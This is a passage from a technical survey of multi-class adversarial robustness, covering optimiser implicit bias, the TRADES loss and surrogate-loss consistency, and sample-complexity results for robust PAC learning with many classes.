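| Spectral descent | spectral | Euclidean |

Sign descent thus favours robustness to an attacker with a limit on the total change to all the pixels. The usual CIFAR-10 attack instead limits the change to each of an image's 3,072 numbers. For that attack, the relevant norm of the weights is the 1-norm, which can be up to 3,072 times the maximum norm.

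Spectral descent is the one method in the family with no real two-class counterpart. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. A two-class classifier has a single weight vector, whose spectral norm is its length, so spectral descent is the same as normalised gradient descent. Fan and colleagues stress that the reduction that worked for gradient descent, joining the weight vectors end to end, fails here. The long vector keeps every weight but loses the rows and columns that define the spectral norm.

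This purely multi-class result is the one most closely tied to robustness. The spectral norm is a Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores, so dividing the score gap by √2 times the spectral norm gives a certified radius. Spectral descent therefore converges to a linear classifier that makes the smallest certified radius among the training examples as large as possible. But this radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. In the example with classes A, B and C, the weights that leave C at a distance of 1.26 are also among the best under the spectral norm.

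Muon, a recent optimiser for language models, applies spectral descent to momentum, a running average of past gradients. Adam, long the standard choice, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size, which comes close to sign descent when successive gradients are similar. Fan and colleagues prove that Adam also converges to the largest score gap for the maximum norm, with a shortfall that shrinks roughly like t^(−1/3). This matches the known two-class rate. They had to bound the gradients class by class to avoid an extra factor for the number of classes.

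Their theorem for Adam omits the stability constant, a tiny number that real implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant included, Adam behaves like sign descent until the gradients become small compared with the constant, then like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes, mainly for two classes, with an extension to many.

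If the steps shrink like 1/√t and the constant is c, the updates start to behave differently after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/c)². For the common default c = 10⁻⁸, (log 1/c)² is about 340. But the classifier is still close to the best one for the maximum norm at that point. Getting close to the best Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/c, and 1/c is 100 million for this default. The maximum-norm result is therefore probably the relevant one in practice. Fan and colleagues had already seen both phases in an experiment with five classes.

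### Training on small batches

These results assume that every step uses the whole training set, while real training uses small batches. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, give a case where sign descent uses one training example per step and never classifies both of its two examples correctly.

In one two-class problem, class 1 has an example at (1, −0.1) and class 2 has an example at (0.1, −1). A linear classifier can separate them easily. But a sign descent step on either example uses only the signs of its coordinates, which are (1, −1) for both. If the weights start at zero, every step therefore moves the difference between the two weight vectors along the line through the origin and (1, −1). Any difference on that line that classifies one example correctly misclassifies the other. This failure occurs with only two classes,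 so the number of classes isn't the cause.

Momentum helps because it averages the gradients of many batches. Li and colleagues prove that, with enough momentum, steepest descent on small batches gets close to the largest score gap for its norm. The proof holds for any number of classes and covers spectral descent. With ten batches per pass through the data, it requires a momentum parameter above about 0.999, even for the largest margin their assumptions allow. In their own experiment with ten classes and ten batches, 0.99 was enough, so the requirement is probably stricter than necessary. They also prove that variance reduction, which corrects each batch's gradient with a full gradient computed once per pass, gives the same limit as full-batch training for any batch size, though the guaranteed convergence is slower.

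Without either technique, small batches can change the boundaries that training converges to. For example, three classes might have one training example each, on three separate axes, at distances 1, 10 and 10 from the origin. Normalised gradient descent on the full training set converges to boundaries that give the first example a margin of 0.995. If the algorithm uses one example at a time, normalisation removes the effect of each example's distance from the origin, and the first example's margin falls to 0.71. Both versions classify all the training data correctly.

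### From linear classifiers to networks

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data to see whether a deep network with ten classes behaves as the linear theory suggests. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and the error on images outside the training set fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network assigns higher probability to its remaining wrong answers as its weights grow. These results fit the theory, but they concern accuracy on clean images, not robustness.

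The theorems cover a deep network only in special cases, for example when the earlier layers have stopped changing and only the last layer is still being trained. The last layer is then a linear classifier whose inputs are the outputs of the earlier layers, and the margin is a distance between those outputs. If the earlier layers can amplify a small change to the image by a factor of 100, a margin of 1 at the last layer guarantees a margin of only 0.01 in the image. The theorems do not limit this factor, whether there are two classes or ten.

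One of Nar and Sastry's results, on deep linear networks, can't extend to more than two classes as it stands. Each layer of such a network only multiplies its input by a weight matrix. The network has one output and is trained with cross-entropy to separate two classes. If the weights converge in direction, every weight matrix ends up with rank 1, so each layer's outputs all lie on a single line. This supports their view that collapsing signals make networks fragile.

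With three or more classes, the last matrix can't collapse to rank 1 if the network is to choose all of them. At rank 1, the K scores for any input would be a multiple of one fixed list of numbers. The class with the highest number would win whenever the multiple was positive, and the class with the lowest would win whenever it was negative, so the network could choose at most two classes. Two dimensions are enough for any number of classes, since the classes can be arranged around a circle. A collapse to rank 2 is therefore still possible with ten classes.

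For real networks, measurements are a better guide than these theorems. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies most clean images correctly but none under attack. Its training may have increased some other margin, but it put little distance between the images and the decision boundary.

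## Whether guarantees for training losses extend to many classes

Adversarial training targets robustness directly, but it minimises a surrogate loss rather than the robust error. Does minimising the loss also minimise the robust error?

A low average loss guarantees a low error for any number of classes, as long as the loss is never smaller than the error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the usual approach for K classes, which is to choose a differentiable loss with this property. Cross-entropy with logarithms to base 2 is one example. When a classifier is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 1. If the average loss under the worst perturbations is 0.03, the robust error is therefore at most 3%.

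This guarantee is useless when the loss can't get that low, for instance because the classes overlap. An average loss of 1 guarantees nothing. Theorists therefore want the loss to be consistent. A loss is consistent for a distribution if, for every sequence of classifiers whose average loss approaches its lowest possible value, the error does too. Adversarial consistency is the same property with the average loss and the error both measured under the worst perturbations. A classifier's excess loss or excess error is the amount by which its average loss or error exceeds the lowest possible value.

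### The two-class theorem behind TRADES

TRADES starts from Zhang and colleagues' decomposition of robust error:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error,

where boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until an attack changes its answer. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, so the formula holds for any number of classes.

The next step covers only two. Let f(x) be the score, y the correct class (+1 or −1) and φ(y·f(x)) the loss. The loss must be calibrated: wherever one class is more likely than the other, every score with the wrong sign must have a higher expected loss than the best score. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), the exponential loss, e^(−s), and the logistic loss all qualify. If φ(0) is at least 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that

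robust error − best ordinary error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess loss) + average of max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ).

The excess loss here is measured without an attack, x′ ranges over the permitted perturbations of x, and λ is any positive number. The function ψ depends on the loss, so an excess of 0.02 contributes 0.02 to the bound with the hinge loss but about 0.20 with the exponential loss. The last term is at least as large as the boundary error, because f(x)f(x′) is negative whenever the attack flips the sign of the score, and the loss is then at least 1. TRADES minimises the ordinary loss plus this last term, and a smaller λ puts more weight on robustness.

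The theorem compares robust error with the best ordinary error instead of the optimal robust error, so it is not a consistency result. In the example of alternating stripes, the best ordinary error is zero but every classifier has a robust error of at least one half, so the right-hand side is also at least one half. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no better bound holds for all distributions. However, the worst case in their proof is a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and so has no decision boundary to attack. The proof therefore provides little information about how tight the robustness term is.

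Zhang and colleagues checked the bound on a network that distinguishes the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST. The robust error was about 0.6%, and the bound was 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points higher. The bound was therefore about twice the robust error, though they call the difference very small.

The TRADES paper says it treats two classes first because many competitions used two-class tasks, and it cites one, a contest to tell birds from bicycles. The competition that TRADES won had 200 classes and required a version of the method that the theorem doesn't cover.

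### What the many-class version changes

With K classes, f(x) is a list of K probabilities, and TRADES minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + max L(f(x), f(x′))/λ,

where L is cross-entropy. Cross-entropy replaces φ in both terms, a comparison between two lists replaces the product of two scores, and λ now divides the loss instead of the product. Zhang and colleagues call this extension a heuristic.

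With many classes, the decomposition still holds, and cross-entropy is still calibrated for ordinary error. The proof fails for boundary error because two lists of probabilities have no product whose sign shows whether the top class has changed.

A short calculation shows that when two lists have different top classes, the cross-entropy between them is at least log 2, or about 0.69, for any K. If the second term were a cross-entropy, dividing it by 0.69 would give an upper bound on boundary error. But in practice TRADES uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the part due to the first list's own uncertainty. If an attack changes (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the cross-entropy is 0.694 but the KL divergence is only 0.0008, so the prediction changes while the second term stays close to zero. This happens even with two classes, so the choice of loss breaks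 the guarantee whatever the number of classes.

Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, prove a bound designed for K classes. For each input, they take a perturbation that changes the predicted class, if one exists. Robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the share of inputs where this perturbation changes the prediction and leaves the correct class with a probability below one half.

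With two classes the bound equals the robust error, but with three it can count an input twice. If a network calls a cat a dog and the attack changes its answer to "ship", the cat adds to both terms of the bound. This cannot happen with two classes, because changing a wrong answer makes it right. ARoW, the training method that Yang and colleagues derive, replaces the test of whether the prediction changes with the KL divergence, so the loss it minimises is again a heuristic. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) avoids comparing two outputs by bounding robust error with a loss between the attacked output and the correct label. This gives an upper bound for any classifier but does not guarantee consistency.

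### Why convex losses can fail under attack

A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The hinge, exponential and logistic losses are convex, and they are consistent when there is no attacker. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proved that no convex loss is consistent under attack for every distribution, even with two classes.

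In a simple counterexample, two equally common classes are spread evenly over the same ball, whose radius is the attacker's budget. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, which is optimal. A second classifier gives the centre a score of −0.01 and every other point a score of 0.01. The attacker can move any input onto the centre or off it, so this classifier's robust error is 100%. Yet its base-2 logistic loss under attack is 1.007, barely above the minimum of 1. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to 1, while the robust error stays at 100%.

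The problem arises where both classes are equally likely. A score of zero then minimizes the average convex loss, which leaves the classifier undecided and easy to push either way. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) states that a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if the average loss over some pair of opposite scores is lower than the loss at a score of zero.

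The ρ-margin loss meets this condition. It is 1 for scores up to zero, falls in a straight line to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays there. A score of ρ gives a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, which averages one half when the two are equally likely. A score of zero always gives a loss of 1, so the classifier does better on average by committing to a class. The drawback is that the loss is flat for negative scores, so its gradient doesn't help correct inputs that the network gets clearly wrong.

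The counterexample also works for K classes, because the data distribution can give all but two of them zero probability. Cross-entropy is therefore not adversarially consistent for any K.

A third class can cause a different failure, even without an attacker. One K-class version of the hinge loss applies it to the score gap, the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves that no convex loss of this kind has a useful guarantee for more than two classes. Suppose an input belongs to class A with probability 40% and to B or C with probability 30% each. If A leads by g, where g is at most 1, the expected loss is at least

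0.4(1 − g) + 0.6(1 + g) = 1 + 0.2g,

so the best choice is no lead at all. With two classes at 60% and 40%, the expected loss is 1 − 0.2g, and training pushes the lead up to 1. The failure requires that no class has a majority, which can't happen with two classes unless they tie.

### When convex losses still work

The ball example is unusual because its two classes are identical. Frank's earlier paper, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), shows when the failure occurs for two-class data that are spread out smoothly, with no probability concentrated on single points or thin surfaces. For such data, the usual convex losses are adversarially consistent exactly when the optimal robust classifier is "unique up to degeneracy".

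Optimal robust classifiers may disagree about some inputs. Frank's condition requires that relabelling any part of the region where they disagree still gives an optimal classifier. In the ball example, "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal and disagree everywhere, but relabelling only the centre doubles the robust error, so the condition fails.

In a less artificial example, two equally common classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 2. When the attacker's budget is below 1, the condition holds and convex losses are consistent. At 1 or above, the attacker can make the classes coincide, and the condition fails.

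The 2025 paper adds rates, which limit the excess robust error for a given excess loss. If the optimal robust error is zero, the excess robust error is at most the excess loss divided by φ(0), which is 1 for the hinge loss. The rate is also favourable if every input is still clearly more likely to belong to one class after the optimal attack. For example, if that class always has a probability of at least 75%, an excess hinge loss of 0.01 limits the excess robust error to about 0.05. In other cases where the uniqueness condition holds, the bound weakens as more attacked inputs come close to even odds. Nobody knows whether these rates are the best possible, or in general which data avoid near-even odds under attack.

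Frank's results all concern two classes, and the proofs rely on a single score and a single probability for the positive class. The K-class theory of García Trillos and García Trillos doesn't supply the missing guarantee for more classes, because it bounds the lowest achievable loss and not the robust error of a classifier whose loss is close to that minimum.

When the optimal robust error is zero, the guarantee does extend to K classes, because the argument at the start of this section shows that the robust error approaches zero if the cross-entropy under attack does. This is probably the most relevant case for images. Dai and colleagues' lower bound on the optimal robust error for CIFAR-10 was still zero at four times the usual Euclidean budget. If the true optimum is also close to zero, the obstacle for networks is getting the loss under attack close to zero, on both training images and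 new ones, rather than inconsistency.

### Guarantees for a restricted set of classifiers

Consistency in this sense allows the classifier to be any function, but a network of a given design can represent only some functions. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) therefore studies consistency relative to a hypothesis set H, the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Zhong's thesis collects H-consistency bounds, which limit a classifier's excess robust error in terms of its excess loss, both measured against the best classifier in H. Several of these bounds apply to problems with K classes and an attacker.

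One guarantee uses the ρ-margin loss, applied to the smallest score gap that the attacker can force. This loss is never smaller than the robust error. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough number brings the loss down to the robust error, because every positive gap eventually exceeds ρ. If H allows such scaling, the lowest loss equals the lowest robust error, so the excess robust error can't exceed the excess loss. This argument holds for any number of classes K.

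If H limits the size of the scores, the bound gets weaker. For example, the factor in Zhong's bound doubles if, at the hardest input, no classifier in H can keep a lead of more than ρ/2 throughout the attacker's region. The theorem also assumes H is symmetric, meaning that the same functions are available for every class's score.

The bounds also contain terms called minimizability gaps. A minimizability gap is the difference between the lowest average loss a single classifier can reach and the lowest average loss possible if each input could have its own classifier. Zhong writes that the gaps are zero in most common cases, but they can be large under attack. In the striped example, the gap for robust error is one half even if H contains every function, because for each input some classifier is robustly right, but no single classifier is robustly right about more than half of the inputs.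 If the gap for the loss is large, the bound may stay above zero even after training has found the best classifier in H.

For practical training, Zhong proposes smooth adversarial comp-sum losses. They have the form

loss on the clean input + ν · (largest change in the score gaps under attack),

where the loss on the clean input can be cross-entropy with all scores divided by ρ, and the change is the Euclidean distance between two lists of K − 1 gaps. Like TRADES, this adds a penalty for instability to an ordinary loss, but it comes with a K-class theorem. The theorem assumes that H is symmetric and that, for every input, some classifier in H keeps all K scores at least ρ apart and in the same order throughout the attacker's region. It needs no condition on the data, unlike Frank's results for convex losses.

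It is weaker in other respects. It compares the smooth loss with the lowest value of a different loss, related to the ρ-margin loss, so minimising the smooth loss need not bring the bound to zero. In the ball example with cross-entropy, scores close to zero still minimise the smooth loss while the robust error is 100%. The derivation also requires ν to be at least √(K−1)/ρ. With ρ = 1, that is 3 for ten classes and about 10 for a hundred. Zhong's experiments use ν = ρ = 1 by default, which meets the requirement only for two classes.

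### Whether the gap has mattered in practice

The ρ-margin loss has a K-class guarantee, but the losses that people train with have only upper bounds or heuristics when the optimal robust error is above zero. TRADES still worked with many classes. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% for the earlier network of Mądry and colleagues. In the 200-class competition, their entry came first out of about 2,000, and attackers needed perturbations 11.4% larger on average than for the runner-up.

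Later comparisons shrank the advantage. Yang and colleagues trained the same type of network with each method and measured these robust accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.98% | 28.66% |
| TRADES | 54.31% | 29.07% |
| ARoW | 55.15% | 30.42% |

In Zhong's largest networks, the smooth loss beat TRADES by 0.72 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on CIFAR-100. Both methods derived from K-class theory therefore did slightly better than TRADES, and gained more with 100 classes than with ten. We would expect this if the missing guarantee mattered more as K grew. But the differences are small, and neither method trained on a loss that its theorem fully covers, so little of the improvement can be attributed to the theory.

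*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES sometimes produces networks that look more robust than they are. The paper likens this to gradient masking, where a network's gradients no longer help an attacker find harmful perturbations that still exist. It advises against fully trusting unmodified TRADES as a baseline for multi-class tasks.

The most direct evidence on the number of classes comes from Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*. They found that TRADES was unstable and failed to converge on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, though it had worked well on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the KL divergence, which sums a term for every class, and argue that hundreds of very unlikely classes dominate the sum.

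That explanation is plausible only in some conditions, because the divergence weights each class by its probability on the clean image. If 990 unlikely classes share 1% of the probability and an attack makes each of them ten times less likely, they add only about 0.02 to the divergence. A fall in the top class from 90% to 30% adds about 0.99. Unlikely classes can contribute most of the divergence when the network spreads much of its probability over them, as it does early in training. Wu and colleagues replaced the KL term with a comparison of the network's internal features, which changes more than the treatment of unlikely classes. A cleaner test would change TRADES only by computing the divergence over just the few most likely classes.

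## How many examples and how much computation robust learning needs

A guarantee for a training loss applies to the loss averaged over all inputs, but training can lower the loss only on a finite set of examples. In Schmidt and colleagues' two-class Gaussian model, robustness takes far more examples than ordinary accuracy. Learning theorists ask more generally how many examples are enough whatever the data look like, and how much computation it takes to learn from them.

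### PAC learning with two classes

The standard framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner receives examples from an unknown distribution and must output a classifier whose error is at most ε above that of the best classifier in a hypothesis set, such as the set of all linear classifiers. It must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ for every possible distribution. (Here ε is the permitted excess error, not the attacker's budget.) The realizable case assumes that some classifier in the set makes no errors, while the agnostic case does not.

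With two classes, a single number, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, determines how many examples this takes. It is the largest number of points that the hypothesis set can label in all 2^d possible ways. Rules of the form "positive above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff makes the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. Up to constant factors, the number of examples needed is (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. Cutting ε from 10% to 1% therefore takes about ten times as many examples in the realizable case and 100 times as many in the agnostic case.

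Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, but only if the learner may be improper, meaning that it may output a classifier from outside the hypothesis set. Their results cover every norm and budget because they allow the attacker any set of perturbations for each input.

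Their counterexample to proper learning is a set of classifiers with a VC dimension of only 1. It uses 3m inputs, so far apart that no two share a permitted perturbation. Each classifier labels every point positive except m, which are permitted perturbations of m different inputs among the 3m. No two classifiers label the same point negative, so the set can't label two points in all four ways.

Suppose that all the data are positive and come from only 2m of the inputs. One classifier has all its flaws at the other m inputs, so it is perfectly robust on these data. A learner with m examples has seen at most m inputs, and it can't tell which of the rest are among the 2m. It must still choose a classifier with m flaws. On average, at least half of those flaws fall on the 2m inputs, so the average robust error is at least 1/4. By combining such constructions for all values of m, Montasser and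 colleagues obtained one hypothesis set on which proper learners fail at every sample size.

Robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier in the hypothesis set with the fewest robust errors on the training examples, is among the methods that fail. Adversarial training is a practical approximation of it. Yet a majority vote among any three classifiers in the example is right everywhere, because no two of them are wrong at the same point. A proper learner can't use this vote because it isn't in the hypothesis set.

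### The bagging proof

The improper learner of 2019 needed a number of examples proportional to d·d*, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and d* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. The dual dimension can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so for d = 10, d* can reach 2,047 and d·d* can reach 20,470. In *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), the same three researchers found a near-optimal learner for each hypothesis set and attacker, and they conjectured that the number of examples it needs depends only on d.

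Two papers settled the question in 2026. In August, Montasser proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough in the realizable case, up to a constant. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same result in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, along with the optimal agnostic rate of (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Both rates match those of ordinary learning, so robustness requires no extra data in this worst-case sense.

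Both learners use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and lets them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version flips a coin for each of m training examples to decide whether to keep it, then runs robust empirical risk minimisation on the kept examples. It does this for all 2^m possible outcomes. In the realizable case, the main argument takes less than two pages:

1. Leave out one example, bag the rest and attack the left-out example. Let q be the number of examples for which the attack succeeds, and for each of them fix one perturbation that fools the vote.
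2. If the vote is wrong at a perturbation, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong there. These are at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers. Averaging over the q perturbations shows that at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong at q/5 or more of them.
3. Since the VC dimension is d, the classifiers can produce at most about (2.72q/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers at the q perturbations. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from a fairly large share of the 2^m subsets.
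4. A classifier trained on an example is right about all its perturbations. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit all the examples that the pattern gets wrong, and only a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets omit q/5 particular examples.

The number of patterns grows only like a power of q, while the share of subsets that omit the examples shrinks exponentially, so both bounds can hold only if q is at most 60d. A left-out example is statistically like a new one, so the expected robust error on new data is at most about 60d/m. A further vote among classifiers trained on initial segments of the data of different lengths gives the guarantee with high probability.

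### What the theorem leaves open in practice

The theorem is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound because the PAC rates describe the hardest distribution for each task, while the lower bound applies to a Gaussian model in which ordinary learning is unusually easy. With 10,000 input numbers, one example is enough for ordinary learning in that model, while robust learning takes on the order of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. For linear classifiers on such inputs, d is about 10,000, so the PAC rate allows at least about 10,000 examples for either task. Robust learning can therefore need many more examples than ordinary learning on a particular distribution without needing more in the worst case.

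The theorem does not show how to get robust networks from existing image collections either. A network that can fit every possible labelling of 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything from those images. The guarantee is also only relative to the best classifier in the hypothesis set, which may not be robust itself.

Robust learning takes more computation than learning without an attacker. The full vote would take 2^m training runs, although a random selection of about d* subsets is enough. Montasser proves that the dependence on d* is unavoidable in general. For some hypothesis sets, a learner that makes fewer than d* training runs has at least a one-third chance of a robust error above 20%, however many examples it has. Without an attacker, a majority vote of three training runs achieves the optimal rate. The difference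 is smaller for many natural hypothesis sets, including linear classifiers, where d* is about the same as d. Each run must also find the classifier with the fewest robust errors, which may itself be hard.

### What replaces the VC dimension with many classes

The idea of "labelling points in every possible way" has several natural generalisations to three or more classes. One of them, the Natarajan dimension, is based on a two-class problem inside the larger one. It is the largest number of points that can each be assigned two different labels so that the hypothesis set produces every combination of them. For example, if the set can label each of ten images "cat" or "dog" independently of the others, the dimension is at least ten, whether or not "ship" is also a possible label.

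The Daniely-Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension has a weaker requirement. For n points, it asks only for a finite collection of labellings in which any labelling can change at any single point and become another labelling in the collection. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, call this a pseudo-cube. They illustrate it with a hexagon, which corresponds to six labellings of two images:

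| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | cat | dog | dog | ship | ship | cat |
| Second image | cat | cat | dog | dog | ship | ship |

Neighbouring columns, including the last and the first, differ in the label of only one image. If the second image is a dog, the first could still be a dog or a ship. Knowing either image's label always leaves two possible labels for the other, so the DS dimension is 2. But no choice of two labels per image gives all four combinations, so the Natarajan dimension is 1. With two classes, every pseudo-cube contains all 2^n labellings and both dimensions equal the VC dimension, but with three classes the two dimensions can differ.

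How much this matters depends on the number of classes, K. When K is fixed, *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) shows that the Natarajan dimension determines the number of examples needed up to a factor of order ln(K)·ln(1/ε). For 1,000 classes, ln(K) is only 6.9. When the number of classes is unlimited, as when an online shop keeps adding products, the Natarajan dimension no longer determines how many examples are needed. Brukhim and colleagues constructed a hypothesis set with a Natarajan dimension of 1 that no algorithm can learn. They also proved that a hypothesis set is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite.

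Some learnable sets with unlimited labels also require improper learners, even without an attacker. With two classes, only the attacker makes improper learning necessary.

### Two dimensions for agnostic learning

In November 2025, Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, showed that agnostic learning depends on both dimensions. Writing DS and Nat for the two, they proved that about

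DS^1.5/ε + Nat/ε²

examples are enough, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on δ. In April 2026, Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, improved this to

DS/ε + Nat/ε²,

which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The improvement came from proving a conjecture that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had made in 2014, with the help of an algebraic result from *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026). In the realizable case, the number of examples is proportional to DS/ε, just as it is proportional to d/ε with two classes.

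The two terms correspond to two stages of learning. The learner first makes a short list of possible labels for each input, then learns to choose from the list. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) explains that the DS dimension controls whether the right label is on the list, and the Natarajan dimension controls the choice from it. If the DS dimension is 1,000 and the Natarajan dimension is 10, the terms are equal at ε = 1%. Making the list takes more examples than choosing from it when ε is larger than that, and fewer when ε is smaller.

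The menu has to meet a stricter condition than usually containing the right label. Cohen and colleagues consider a case where the label is 0 one third of the time and otherwise one of K other labels, all equally likely. The hypothesis set consists of the classifiers that give every input the same label. A menu of all the labels except 0 contains the right one two thirds of the time. But with K = 1,000, any label chosen from it is right less than 0.1% of the time, while always answering 0 is right one third of the time. They therefore require that whenever a classifier in the hypothesis set is right, its answer is almost always on the menu. With two classes, this stage is unnecessary because the menu never needs more than two labels.

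### Robust learning with many classes

Nobody appears to have published a K-class version of the 2026 robustness theorem. Hanneke and Shaeiri's paper and Montasser's both assume two labels throughout. The closest work is *On Robust Multiclass Learnability* (Xu and Liu, 2022), which covers only proper learners.

The graph dimension of a hypothesis set is the largest number of points, each with a reference label, on which the set can produce every pattern of agreement and disagreement with those labels. Xu and Liu adapted the 2019 counterexample to show that a set with a graph dimension of 1 may still have no robust proper learner. They then defined versions of the graph and Natarajan dimensions that account for the attacker. The adversarial graph dimension gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and the adversarial Natarajan dimension gives a lower bound. Without an attacker,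 the ordinary dimensions are both finite or both infinite when K is fixed. Xu and Liu constructed a case where the adversarial Natarajan dimension is finite but the adversarial graph dimension is infinite, so the lower bound can be finite for a set that no proper learner can learn under attack.

Linear classifiers avoid this problem. With D input numbers and K classes, both ordinary dimensions lie between (D − 1)(K − 1) and a constant times DK·ln(DK). Xu and Liu prove that the adversarial versions have the same order under p-norm attacks. The number of examples a linear classifier needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to K, and adding an attacker changes it by at most logarithmic factors.

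*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) gives an earlier result for improper learners that covers any hypothesis set with a finite graph dimension, but it assumes the attacker has at most k possible perturbations of each input. In the two-class bound, the number of examples grows like k·log(k) times the VC dimension, and the K-class extension replaces the VC dimension with the graph dimension. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget, each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can take up to 17 values, so k is around 10^3780 and the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

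The 2026 counting proof suggests a better K-class bound, at least in the realizable case. Its steps depend only on whether each classifier is right or wrong at a point. If the class with the most votes is wrong, at least half of the classifiers are wrong, whatever K is. The number of right-or-wrong patterns depends on the graph dimension, so the graph dimension can replace d in the argument. For a fixed K, the resulting bound is larger than a rate based on the Natarajan dimension by at most a factor of order log(K). This doesn't contradict Xu and Liu's negative result, because the vote is an improper learner.

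The argument fails when the number of labels is unlimited, because a learnable hypothesis set can then have an infinite graph dimension. Whether a finite DS dimension is enough for robust learning remains open. Extending the agnostic proof to many classes also requires more than replacing one dimension with another, because Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner sets one threshold on a two-class score.

### Random label noise with two classes and three

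The sharpest change between two classes and three is in computation, and it occurs with wrong training labels rather than perturbed inputs. In random classification noise, an example of true class i receives the label j with a fixed probability Hᵢⱼ. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues studied this noise for linear classifiers in *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (2025). They measure how clearly the correct label stands out using the separation, which is the smallest difference between Hᵢᵢ and Hᵢⱼ over all pairs of different classes i and j.

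With two classes, polynomial-time algorithms reach the lowest possible error for any distribution of inputs. With three classes, a number of examples polynomial in the input dimension is still enough in principle, but finding the classifier may take far too much computation. This noise matrix has the property that makes the problem hard:

| True class | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
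| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The correct label is always the most common, by at least 10 percentage points, but an even mixture of inputs from classes 1 and 2 has exactly the same label frequencies as class 3. In the proof, classes 1 and 2 occupy thin interleaved slices along a hidden direction, so any coarse average mixes them and the labels seem unrelated to the inputs. (A linear classifier can represent these slices if its inputs include powers and products of simpler measurements.) With only two classes, this could happen only if both had identical label frequencies, and then the labels would contain no information about the class.

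The hardness result covers statistical-query algorithms. Each query specifies a bounded function of the input and label, and the algorithm receives that function's average, accurate to within a set tolerance, instead of individual examples. Many standard methods work this way, including the known algorithms for the two-class problem. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues prove that, for three classes and a separation of 0.1, no efficient statistical-query algorithm can always come within ε of the lowest possible error, even when the noise matrix is known.

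They also prove that with more classes and a smaller separation, even an error within a chosen constant factor of the lowest is out of reach. If the separation may shrink as the number of input dimensions grows, efficient statistical-query algorithms can't do noticeably better than random guessing. In one example with 100 classes, adding 1% noise makes any error below 99% hard to reach.

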